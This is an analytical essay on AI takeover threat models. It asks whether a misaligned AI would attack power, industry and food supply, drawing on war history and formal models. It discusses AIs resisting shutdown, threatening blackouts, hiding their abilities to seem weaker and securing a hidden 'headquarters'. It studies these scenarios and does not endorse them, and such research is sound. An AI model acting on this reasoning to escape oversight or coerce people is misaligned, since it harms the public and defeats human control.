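# Would a misaligned AI attack industry and food supply? Weak points in catastrophic risk

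## Takeover, critical infrastructure and weak points

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans. Researchers who study catastrophic risk (the risk of disasters large enough to kill much of humanity or bring down its civilisation) disagree about what such systems would do with the power stations, factories and farms that keep more than eight billion people alive. An AI might wreck them to win quickly, but doing so could cut off its own supply of electricity and human-made chips. People could also lose food and power without any attack, if an AI already in charge put the land and energy to other uses.

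People debating this tend to conflate whether an AI could bring these systems down, whether it would gain anything by doing so, and whether people would recover afterwards. Even if an AI could bring them down, it might not gain from doing so, and people might still recover.

### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had required identical behaviour during training, so the agent's scores could not have shown which goal it had learned.

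Misalignment comes in degrees, and some misaligned AIs, such as a program that collects coins, are harmless. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would also count as misaligned. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that good enough safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control. The AIs that matter for catastrophic risk have goals that give little or no weight to human lives and human rule, and are able to act on those goals.

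Takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against the will of humans. Suppose AI systems run most of the world's companies, computer networks and military drones, then stop taking orders, and no government or army can make them obey or do without them. That is a takeover, even if nobody has died. This definition is close to the one in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. That essay's definition excludes AIs controlled by a group of humans, and AIs that gained their power through trade with people and largely kept their side of the deals. A dictator who conquered the world with obedient AI would therefore be a different kind of disaster. So would a slow drift in which AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer steer it, which Bales mentions and sets aside in *AI Takeover and Human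 Disempowerment*.

The usual argument for AI takeover is that resources and power help with almost any goal, so an AI could have a reason to seek them even if it didn't hate people or crave power for its own sake. Bales uses money as an example. More money usually helps more, so a system that picks its actions by how well they serve its goal has a reason to get it. The same goes for computers, energy and machinery. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, more electricity, and no human able to turn the AI off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals converge on the same means.

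Thorstad argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Takeover also requires much more than wanting some power, since the AI would have to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering everyone. The logic seems right, but whether an AI would have similar scruples is an empirical question that depends on what its training instils. Bales sets out the argument that AI will seek power and takes it seriously, but still guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

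Even if an AI is trying to take over and a blackout would be useful at some moment, it does not follow that the AI would cause one, since the blackout might deprive it of something it needs more.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

An AI takeover and its outcome for humanity are separate matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how safeguards could fail, distinguishes three endpoints.

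Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not count. Civilisational collapse is a large and persistent decline in the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that sustain today's global civilisation. It becomes irreversible when the survivors have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilised future, even one very different from the present. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People could still be numerous, and even prosperous.

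These endpoints can overlap, and they need not occur in sequence. Disempowerment can happen without any disaster, and extinction can happen without a collapse first. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a widespread failure of infrastructure, such as food or electricity supply, is not in itself any of the three. People live all over the globe, and some depend on modern systems far less than others, so anyone who predicts extinction from such a failure has to explain what would kill the survivors. Permanence also needs its own evidence, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover after a hundred.

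A lasting takeover is already disempowerment, whatever happens to the power stations. The fate of electricity, industry and food determines how many of the disempowered survive and whether they keep anything to rebuild with. Bales distinguishes "incapacitation", the loss of people's power to get food and shelter and build a decent life, from "disenfranchisement", the loss of influence over civilisation, which comes closest to the third endpoint. A famine could incapacitate people in this sense even if no AI were in control.

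### What depends on what

European Union law defines critical infrastructure broadly as any facility, equipment, network or system necessary to a service that is crucial for society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Here the term covers only systems whose failure quickly endangers many lives, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and food supply.

The production of a loaf of bread shows how these systems depend on one another. The bakery and the mill run on electricity. The wheat comes by lorry and perhaps by ship, and both burn oil. The farmer burns diesel to plough and harvest, and spreads nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mostly from natural gas. Phosphate fertiliser takes sulphuric acid, and the sulphur for that is mostly a by-product of processing oil and gas. The tractor, the lorry and the mill need spare parts from factories, which also need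 electricity. The dependencies are circular, because many power stations burn gas or coal that arrives by pipeline, rail or ship, the pumps and refineries need electricity, and the engineers who keep these systems running need food.

In 2026 war with Iran strained part of this chain by all but closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), put the strait's share of world exports at around 35% for crude oil, 20% for liquefied natural gas, 20–30% for fertiliser and roughly half for sulphur, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Strait of Hormuz crisis*. Semafor's *Growing fertilizer shortage risks global food crisis* reported that fertiliser companies around the world slashed production because they could not get enough sulphur. By mid-June the conflict had helped push up the price of oil by 50%,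 natural gas by 25% and urea, the most widely traded nitrogen fertiliser, by 55%, the FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero, told Erkul and Seker (2026) in *Strait of Hormuz disruptions may boost food inflation*. Wheat had risen by only 8%, which Torero attributed to stocks from the previous harvest still softening the impact.

Half a year without normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz has not so far stopped the world from growing grain. The strait was still closed in mid-September, when the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) described a mixed picture for prices and supplies. In October the FAO was forecasting the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026), although S&P Global warned of trouble in 2027 if the disruption continued. A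 large world harvest does not help people who cannot afford a share of it, and poorer countries had much less room to adapt.

That makes the strait a good test of what a weak point is. A weak point is a part of a system whose failure would stop much else, and which is hard to substitute and slow to repair or replace. The EU law uses similar criteria. Governments must consider how many users and other sectors rely on a service, how severe and how long a disruption could be, and whether alternatives exist. Hormuz looks alarming because so much depends on it, but less so once substitutes are considered, since there were other suppliers and routes, and farmers could use less fertiliser or change crops.

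Replacement time means little without knowing how long stocks will last. If a region has sixty days of grain and its main supply line takes forty days to repair, people pay more for bread but the grain does not run out. If it has forty days of grain and the repair takes sixty, the stores are empty for twenty days. Real shortages are seldom this clear-cut, because rationing would stretch the grain and some food would arrive by other routes.

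Several services can also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a cascade, in which a failure spreads from one service to others that depend on it, from a common weakness that brings several down under the same conditions. If ten power companies use the same faulty software, for example, all ten could have blackouts on the same morning without one causing another.

### Vulnerability, threat and risk

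Infrastructure protection specialists use the words "vulnerability", "threat" and "risk" more strictly than most people do. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose definitions the emergency agency FEMA reproduces, defines a vulnerability as a physical feature or way of operating that leaves something open to exploitation or susceptible to a given hazard. A threat is a person, organisation, event or action with the potential to do harm. Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, and it depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be.

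The Strait of Hormuz shows why it is useful to distinguish vulnerability from threat. The strait was as narrow in 2025 as in 2026, and the world relied on it just as heavily. The threat changed between those years, but the vulnerability had existed for decades.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) approved of treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences (*Risk = f(T, V, C)*). The formula does not specify how the three combine, but it does rule out concluding that the danger of an attack must be high just because food supply is fragile and a misaligned AI would be very capable. That common argument leaves out whether the AI would choose to attack.

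A storm does not choose where to land based on the damage it will do, so an engineer can estimate the weather first and the strength of the roof afterwards. When an agent chooses its actions, the threat depends on the target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. More devastating consequences may make an attack more tempting to a distant human enemy but less tempting to an AI that draws its power from the same grid as its victims.

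### Before, during and after a takeover

A misaligned AI's reasons to attack infrastructure depend heavily on the stage of the takeover. Before a takeover, the AI relies on infrastructure that people run, and people who notice something wrong can still investigate, restrict or switch off the AI. Damaging the grid would harm the AI and draw attention to it. During the struggle, both sides need supplies, but the AI may have won enough machines and territory that losses on both sides would hurt its opponents more. Redwood Research expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people at this stage, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so, and notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many.

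Once the AI is secure and has nobody left to defeat, the rapid growth of AI-run factories, power plants and mines could still take over the land and resources people live on. Redwood Research rightly counts deaths from this industrial expansion separately from deaths in the takeover, since an AI might spare people in one period but not the other.

The borders between the periods are not sharp. An AI might hold most of the world's power and still face some pressure from the remaining humans. It might also defeat every army but still need human workers to run its power stations. Whether an AI could survive the loss of human industry is therefore a separate question from whether people could threaten it.

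For each period, then, the question is this:

- Before a takeover: would damage to electricity, industry or food supply raise a misaligned AI's chance of eventually taking over, when the AI still depends on those systems and people can still repair them and respond?
- During the struggle: could the AI do damage that weakened human resistance more than it weakened the AI, and would enough survive for people to recover if the attempt failed?
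- After the AI is secure: would it keep running the systems that feed people, or at least leave people the land and energy to feed themselves, and if it did neither, could anyone survive?

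## The comparison with a hostile civilisation

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses a thought experiment to answer the many people who think an AI without hands could do little harm to power stations or farms, let alone defeat every army. Karnofsky imagines highly skilled humans on another planet who are about as numerous as we are, are multiplying fast, and want to bring down our civilisation. They have no weapons or soldiers here, only an internet connection. Karnofsky thinks we should be worried about them, and should therefore be worried about a large population of AIs without bodies.

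### The premises

The argument behind the comparison runs as follows:

1. Each AI can do anything that a human working remotely from a computer can do, perhaps as well as a scientist, software engineer or financial trader. It need not be any cleverer than that.
2. There are a great many AIs. Developing one takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year.
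3. Their number grows, because the copies earn money, rent more computers and work out how to run more copies on each machine.
4. They all want to overthrow humanity, and they coordinate.
5. They can affect the physical world by paying, persuading or threatening people, and by operating robots and weapons remotely.

Karnofsky argues that if all this is true, the AIs could defeat the rest of the world combined, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

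The number of copies is estimated by dividing the computation needed to train the AI by the computation needed to run one copy for a year. For an AI arriving around 2036, Karnofsky assumes about 10^30 calculations for training and 10^14 per second to run each copy. The computing used in training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many workers would equal around 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Both inputs are rough, and the estimate depends on the developer being able to keep using the training computers or pay for as many again. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the AIs would still outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than ten to one.

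Karnofsky openly assumes that the AIs are hostile and coordinated, and asks only what would happen then. The thought experiment is therefore about ability, and it gives a good reason not to treat an AI's lack of a body as a guarantee of safety. Karnofsky also argues that when people build something able to end civilisation, the question should be why it wouldn't be dangerous. It seems fair to ask AI developers this, but the question doesn't help predict what a hostile AI would do to a power station.

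### Farms and factories of their own

The comparison works well for numbers and skill, if the premises about them are right. It also works for coordination, though less certainly. Copies of one system can exchange messages instantly and may well have the same goals, but the goals of AIs from different developers might conflict.

The comparison fails on supplies, because the civilisation on the other planet has its own farms and factories. If every power station on Earth stopped, that civilisation would lose only its connection to us, while an AI running in our data centres would stop as soon as the backup generators ran out of fuel.

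The example also assumes that the hostile civilisation has nothing to gain from keeping our industry intact. It cannot use our factories or eat our wheat, so destroying things is about all it can do to us. An AI on Earth, however, could use the same factories to make robots and computers.

Karnofsky sees part of this difficulty. Once people realised what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", property they controlled where they could run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. They might get it through human allies who buy the land in their own names, or by hiding inside a company's computers while appearing to do their jobs. A headquarters would protect them from being switched off. Whether they could also keep it supplied with electricity and new chips without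 human industry is a harder question, but if they could, the comparison with another planet would fit.

Before then, civil war is a better comparison. Karnofsky uses it to make a different point, that rebels avoid doomed attacks and wait until they have a real chance of winning. Rebels also eat from the same fields as the government's soldiers, so they have to consider their own food supply before they burn anything.

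### Blockade, bombing and blackouts

Human powers have often tried to win by cutting off an enemy's food, fuel or industry. In the First World War, Britain and France blockaded Germany by sea from the English Channel to Norway. *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020) reports that by 1918 Germany was importing a fifth of its pre-war volume of goods, and that between 478,500 and 800,000 civilians died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition over the war. Cox's *The blockade in the first World War* puts the deaths from the blockade itself at 424,000 to 763,000, or 0.5–1% of the population.

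Kramer thinks the blockade gets too much of the blame for Germany's hunger in the First World War. Pre-war experts estimated that Germany imported only 10–20% of its food. Germany then lost two-thirds of its male farm workers and many of its horses to the war, and farmers planted much less. Those with surplus potatoes hoarded them or fed them to livestock while people in the cities ate turnips. Germany had also gone to war with several of its main suppliers, which were unlikely to keep selling to it even without a blockade. Kramer reckons that the blockade and the rest of the Allies' economic warfare explain at most half of the external damage, and that failures inside Germany probably did more harm. Food supplies were somewhat better in 1918 than in 1917, although the blockade was by then almost total, and the Allies won the war on the battlefield.

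Germany tried to do the same to Britain. Its naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would make Britain's position intolerable within about five months. In the first four months of the 1917 campaign, submarines sank an average of almost 630,000 tons a month. The planners had forecast the damage accurately but badly misjudged Britain's response. Instead of giving in, Britain sent merchant ships in guarded convoys, rationed food, ploughed up more land and went on buying North American grain on credit.

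The best-documented attack on an industrial economy is the Allied bombing of Germany in the Second World War. Investigators for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) followed the advancing armies, collecting factory records and questioning German leaders. They found that the Allies had dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs and lost nearly 160,000 airmen. The bombing killed at least 305,000 people on the ground and left 7.5 million homeless. Even so, German arms production rose for most of the campaign. The German air force received 15,596 aircraft in 1942, before the main raids on the aircraft factories, and 39,807 in 1944, when the raids hit every known aircraft plant in the country.

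Germany had idle machines, ample stocks and many workers it could move to repairs. When bombers hit the town that made about half of its ball bearings, output there fell to 35% of the earlier level. Managers drew on stocks, redesigned equipment to take other bearings and spread production over more sites, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. The economy collapsed in the winter of 1944–45, after the Allies had won control of the air and could bomb the same targets as often as they liked. Workers rebuilding synthetic fuel plants came to expect another raid as soon as they finished. The largest of these plants at first restarted within days of each raid, and it took 22 attacks over a year to hold it to an average of 9% of capacity.

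By February 2026 Russia had carried out 5,796 strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid, according to a study by the research project Green Deal Ukraine, summarised in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. At the worst point of the winter of 2025–26, the conventional power stations still available could supply 10.5–12 gigawatts, against an estimated peak demand of about 18. Every power plant in the country had suffered damage by January, according to energy minister Denys Shmyhal in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Енергийният министър на Украйна*. Nights in the north were as cold as −22°C at the time.

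The grid kept working, though homes and businesses across the country had power cuts. The Green Deal Ukraine study credits protective works, fast repairs, equipment reserves and the grid's workers, although 25–30% of posts at critical sites are vacant. In November 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. Many of the stations hit will stay offline into next summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). After more than four and a half years of war, Russia has made life in Ukraine much harder but has not forced it to surrender.

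In all these campaigns, the attacker could do without what it was destroying. Britain lost a large trading partner but could still buy from the rest of the world, and blackouts in Kyiv don't cut off Moscow's electricity.

### Keeping the factories running

Germany behaved quite differently towards factories it could occupy. When it took over the Czech lands in March 1939, it acquired about 470 armoured vehicles, according to Blumberg (2017). One of the Czech light tanks did so well in trials that the German army ordered 325 more, almost identical to the original. When Germany invaded Poland that September, Czech designs made up a tenth of its tank force. The largest Czech arms maker, the Škoda Works, went on producing under German direction. *Okupační politika v průmyslu protektorátu Čechy a Morava na příkladu Škodových závodů* (Fabianková and Burianová, 2021) describes how the occupiers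 restructured Czech industry around the needs of the German war economy.

Germany went on to do this across much of Europe. France and the Netherlands each handed over between a third and a half of their industrial output, according to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*, and money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. These contributions were larger than historians used to believe, and may partly explain why Germany withstood bombing as well as it did. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied occupations from Belgium in the First World War to Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe and concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate.

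Seized industry produces less than an invader hopes. The conquests of 1940 added 17 million tons of steelmaking capacity to Germany's 23 million, but combined output never came near 40 million tons, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey called production in the occupied countries troublesome and deficient. Dutch farmers left perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their output unreported. An invader can accept these losses because it still gets far more than it would if it had destroyed the factories and farms.

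### What decides between wrecking and keeping

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the attacker needed the asset and expected to keep it. During the First World War, Germany first exploited Belgian coal and industry, then in 1917–18 dismantled machinery and carried it home. Kramer recounts that this continued until the last weeks before defeat. Belgian factories were as useful as before, but Germany was running out of time to use them. Similarly, an AI would have less reason to spare the grid it runs on if it expected to lose the grid anyway.

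The value of attacking industry also depends on how long the attacker expects the war to last. Before 1941, according to the Survey, Hitler planned to overrun each enemy too quickly for its factories to matter, so Germany did not build its air force to destroy an enemy's economy. Blockade and bombing work slowly. Even in 1945, the full effects of Germany's economic collapse had not reached the front lines when Allied troops overran them. An AI that expected to win in a few days would gain little from ruining steelworks, because soldiers can fight for months with the equipment they already have. Such an attack would be more useful in a war lasting years, if the attacker's own supplies held out.

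An attacker's goal also affects when it stops. Britain and France wanted Germany to accept their terms, and could ease their blockade once it did. They partly relaxed it in March 1919 and lifted it in July, after Germany had signed the peace treaty. An attacker that wanted to eliminate a population would have no such reason to stop, and would aim to cause famine rather than only threaten it.

An attacker that wants to keep a country's industry may not spare its people. Germany needed French and Czech workers, which gave it some reason to keep them fed, but it also murdered most of the Jews in the Czech lands while the factories there ran at full capacity. An AI with enough robots to run the factories would not need human workers, so it would lack even this reason to feed anyone. The Czech arms works are therefore good evidence that a conqueror may spare industry, but they are no evidence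 that it will spare the inhabitants.

Expecting to live with the consequences can also make an attacker or defender more careful. Germany needed nitrogen for both fertiliser and explosives, and through 1944 it diverted nitrogen from its farms to make explosives. A few weeks before the war ended, armaments minister Albert Speer returned some of it to agriculture because he had decided that the war was lost and the next harvest mattered more.

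### Objections to the analogies

A handful of wars between industrial states is a small and unrepresentative sample. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey warned against assuming that what had worked or failed over Germany would do the same under other conditions. Weapons and economies have since changed. Germany in 1943 had plenty of slack, with many factories on a single shift, whereas a modern company may hold only a few days' stock of parts. Ukraine provides some reassurance that a modern grid can survive years of attack, but it is only one country.

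Countries under attack have often had outside help. Ukraine imports electricity and equipment from its neighbours, Britain had American grain, and Germany bought food through the neutral Netherlands until the Allies tightened their controls. If a takeover attempt damaged infrastructure everywhere at once, no unharmed country would be left to send transformers or wheat. Past recoveries are therefore probably too optimistic a guide to a worldwide attack.

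All of these campaigns used enormous numbers of ships, aircraft, missiles or drones. They cannot show how much lasting harm an attacker could do through computer networks alone, which is the situation Karnofsky describes. An AI limited to the internet might find it at least as hard to keep a country's factories shut as the Allies did in 1943. But it could recruit people and take over machines until it was no longer limited to the internet.

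Scruples, allies and voters also restrain human attackers, however weakly. In the autumn of 1914 the British government did not intend to starve German civilians, but by March 1915 it was blocking all goods, including food. Nobody knows what, if anything, would restrain an AI. Its training might give it firmer restraints than humans have, or none.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that none of these governments depended on the systems they were attacking, as an AI still running on human industry would. The cases do show that a hostile power does not always wreck its enemy's industry, but sometimes destroys valuable things. Predicting what a particular AI would do then depends mostly on finding out how much it needs these systems and what it wants.

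## Reasons an AI might have to attack, and reasons not to

If a misaligned AI attacked the systems that keep people alive, it would more likely do so for practical reasons than out of hatred. It might bring down electricity or food supply to win a struggle with people, or to get ahead of another AI. Redwood Research allows that an AI might want people dead as an end in itself, since people feature so prominently in its training, but thinks this is unlikely to be a large factor.

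### Fighting people, and threatening them

Armies and governments depend on electricity, fuel and food, so an AI trying to seize power could cut off those supplies to weaken resistance. This makes sense only if the AI would lose less than people would, and if the shortages would weaken resistance before the struggle ended. In the world wars, shortages were slow to have that effect.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that people might switch off. In each period the AI earns one unit of reward, and people shut it down with probability *p*. It can instead fight at the start, paying a single cost *C*, and never face shutdown again. The AI values each period's reward at a fraction *γ* of the one before, so a patient AI has a *γ* close to 1. Fighting pays when

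*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

The first term is the reward the AI expects if it fights, and the second is the reward it expects if it never does. With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the terms are 99 and about 50, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' reward to eliminate the risk. A less patient AI, with *γ* = 0.9, would give up less than four periods' reward, even if the risk were 10%.

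Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds. If a failed attack led to shutdown, the patient AI would need about a 51% chance of winning even if fighting caused it no losses, and wrecking the grid that ran its computers would cause it large losses. If its chances were improving, it might do better to wait. The model gives the AI a reason to escape human control, but that is not necessarily a reason to attack food or power. If it could make itself impossible to switch off without causing a blackout, it would get the same reward with smaller losses.

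An AI might also lose less by threatening an attack than by carrying one out. Suppose it warns a government that it will cause blackouts unless officials stop trying to switch it off. If they give in, the AI stays on and still has the grid. But an AI running on the same grid would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, so officials might not believe it. To give in, they would also have to trust it not to make more demands.

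Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model of war to examine when bargaining fails. Suppose two sides have equal chances of winning, and fighting would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. On average each would get 40% from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one side can't trust the other to keep the deal. Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually bad between people and AIs. Nobody has fought a war against AIs, and test scores are a poor guide to who would win one. An AI that is growing stronger also can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, which tempts people to attack early and the AI to attack before they do.

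Countries at war often respect unspoken limits, such as not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks that people and AIs would find such limits harder to agree on, because AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own to protect. Farms would be especially exposed, since an AI doesn't need food. Both sides would need electricity, so a truce over power stations seems easier to imagine.

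Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent a war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats bargaining as a separate skill that an agent may lack even if it is very good at other things. Two capable agents can still end up in a destructive conflict if they commit to incompatible demands or disagree about what is fair. An AI might therefore carry out a threat that it had hoped never to carry out.

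### Rival AIs

People who have built one powerful AI could build another, and the second might defeat the first even if people never could. An AI that had taken over could prevent this by killing people or ruining the industry they would need. This argument assumes that people could still build a rival after the takeover, and that stopping them by force would be easier than watching them.

An AI that already controls the world could, it seems, fairly easily watch for people building a rival. Training a powerful AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. The AI could take control of the chip supply without attacking farms, so fear of a rival is a poor reason to starve people. It would be a better reason if new methods let people train a dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers, or if the AI's hold on power were weak. Redwood Research suggests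 that killing most people might make an AI that had gained only partial power more likely to keep it.

The rival might also be an AI that already exists. Suppose several AI systems with different goals have pushed people aside and are fighting over what is left. Building up industry a few days sooner would make almost no difference to the total they can eventually have, but if they are evenly matched, a lead of a few days might decide which of them gets most of it. Each might then seize the land and fuel that people live on, or strike a grid that its rival uses, without any hostility toward people. Redwood Research adds that having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass deaths.

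AIs in this position would have good reason to make a deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on settlements between rival powers whose leaders rely on AI, argues that an agreement only has to be better than attacking first or being decisively outgunned within months. But faster change in the world makes it harder for either side to trust the other's promises. The war might also end too quickly for extra land or fuel to matter if one AI pulled far ahead. Even so, a war between AIs seems the hardest of these motives to dismiss, because it would apply even if people posed no threat.

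### What it costs to leave people alone

An AI able to destroy humanity might still offer a settlement, because it would lose something by fighting. Neither side has reason to accept a deal worse for it than fighting, so the AI would concede at most what it would lose in the fight, plus the value of anything people supply.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a simple calculation of how much an AI would give up for a deal with people. Suppose an AI working alone could produce 90% of what it produces with human help, and would lose another 5% in a conflict with people. It would then give up at most 15% of the available resources for a deal. If people needed 20% to be as well off as they were before AI, the AI would reject any deal that gave them that much. People might have to settle for less, leaving them worse off than if they had never built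 the AI.

Mohseni assumes that people will lose both kinds of leverage as AIs improve, because AIs will need less human labour and the same amount of resistance will take a smaller share of a richer AI's output. This assumption could be wrong if people keep finding new work that AIs need from them.

Farming takes up about a third of the world's land. If all eight billion people lived as densely as Bangladeshis do, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would still occupy more than 4% of the world's land. An AI might be able to ruin their food supply using resources worth far less to it than that land. If so, it would gain more from destroying people than from any settlement that left them enough to live on.

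That comparison assumes the attack would take little effort. Allied bombers damaged German factories quickly, but keeping them shut took repeated raids over a long time. An AI would also have to consider the damage to anything it used.

The comparison also depends on how long the AI would want the land. Suppose leaving people enough to live on reduces its output by 5% each year. Over ten years it would lose half a year's output, so attacking is worthwhile only if the AI would lose less than that by doing so. If it expected to move its industry into space after two years and had no further use for the land, leaving people enough to live on would reduce its output by only about five weeks' worth in total.

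Early delays may matter more than these calculations suggest, because they also delay everything the AI builds later. Even allowing for this, Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would reduce the resources AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

An AI would need some reason to leave people alone, even if doing so meant giving up little. Mohseni points out that an AI that doesn't need people, fear them or care about them loses a little with every field it leaves to them. Such an AI would attack if the attack took fewer resources than the fields would provide. But because it would gain so little, even a slight concern for people could be enough to stop it.

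### Trade and avoidance

Barnett, whose argument Mohseni discusses, holds that an AI has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them, even though they would then be easy to defeat. An AI that was better than people at every job could become very rich by selling its work, without the risks of a war. It might also want strong property laws, in case a newer AI tried to rob it.

Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who only wanted to live comfortably. But an AI with unlimited goals would respect people's property only while it stood to lose more than it gained by breaking the law. Once AIs were far stronger than people, the law would depend on another AI to enforce it, or on some restraint within the AI itself.

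Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI too strong for any government to punish may hold back. For example, suppose the AI could seize everything people make, which would bring in 100 units this year but only 10 a year afterwards, because people would have little reason to go on producing. It could instead tax them and collect 40 units every year. Taxing is better for the AI as long as it values next year's goods at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Destroying the factories would be worse for it than either, since it would get nothing from them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI is short-sighted.

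All this assumes that people make something the AI wants. *AGI & War*, a reply to Garett Jones's suggestion that the powerful usually prefer trade to plunder, points out that people are currently an economy's most valuable resource. Killing them is therefore wasteful, but it would be less so if machines did most of the work. Mohseni notes that people's work would also have to be worth more than the resources they needed. When tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules in the United States, most of the animals disappeared, although they could still have pulled a plough.

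In Saklakov's model, patience makes an AI more willing to fight for its freedom because it has a long future to protect, while in Thompson's it makes an AI less willing to ruin the people it rules. Both can be true, since an AI could take over by force and then keep human industry running, much as Germany did with the Czech arms works. A short-sighted AI might not bother to take over, and Redwood Research expects it to be more willing to accept deals from people. If it did gain control, it would be more willing to ruin the people it ruled.

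AIs and people might also avoid conflict with each other. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and seldom attack the young monkeys, which would be easy prey. People rarely try to wipe out jellyfish, because it is easier to swim elsewhere. An AI might likewise build its own power supply rather than fight over an existing one.

We can't judge how likely a misaligned AI is to attack people from examples in nature. As an AI became stronger, avoiding people and destroying them would both become easier, so its strength alone doesn't show which it would choose. People leave jellyfish alone partly because jellyfish have nothing people want, and have done much more harm to animals that live on good farmland.

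### Secrecy and allies

An AI that people still trust has a lot to lose by attacking. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to seem weaker than it is. An attack on electricity or food could reveal its real abilities within a day. People would then have a strong reason to cut off its computers, and governments that had been competing over AI might work together. Germany's attacks on shipping brought it a new opponent in 1917, when its return to sinking merchant ships without warning helped bring the United States into the First World War.

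Hunger and blackouts would also hurt people who might have helped the AI. Before it had enough robots, an AI would need people to buy property, repair machines and guard buildings. Redwood Research says an AI might want to kill fewer people partly to keep human allies during such a transition.

The need for secrecy gives an AI a reason not to attack only while its goals are hidden. If people already knew its goals, an attack would reveal much less, and the AI might decide it had to act before they shut it down. The risk of exposure could also fail to deter it if people were slow to tell an attack from an ordinary breakdown, so being able to find the cause of a blackout quickly is useful even before anyone suspects an AI.

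### Why weaker AIs may do more harm

A very strong AI could probably win without starving anyone, but a weaker one might have to weigh the damage against a better chance of winning. Suppose that an attack on food and power would destroy a tenth of what an AI hoped to win. An AI with a 99% chance of winning without the attack would do better not to attack, since even certain victory would then be worth only 90% of the original prize. An AI with a 40% chance, which the attack would raise to 60%, would do better to attack, because its expected winnings would rise from 40% of the original prize to 54%.

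A weaker AI would also find it harder to control people it had defeated. It might see killing them as the only safe choice, whereas a stronger AI could guard them, or disarm them and let them live. It might have to make threats to get its way, and carry some of them out to be believed. It might not be able to wait until it was stronger if its developer planned to replace it with a newer AI with different goals.

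A weaker AI would probably depend more on human industry, so attacking that industry would harm it more. The AIs with the most reason to attack may therefore be those of intermediate strength, which can keep themselves running without people but are not strong enough to be safe from them.

An AI vastly more powerful than humans would have little need to attack people, but its strength wouldn't guarantee restraint. Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AIs of roughly human-level power because a much stronger AI would lose almost nothing by fighting.

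### When each motive applies

Before a takeover, most of these motives are weak. There is no open resistance to break, and an attack would warn people while they could still switch the AI off. Fear of a rival might still be a motive if another developer were about to finish a stronger system, but quietly delaying that project would be safer for the AI than damaging a country's electricity supply. An AI that expected to be shut down within days would have less to lose, and might resort to threats or an early attack.

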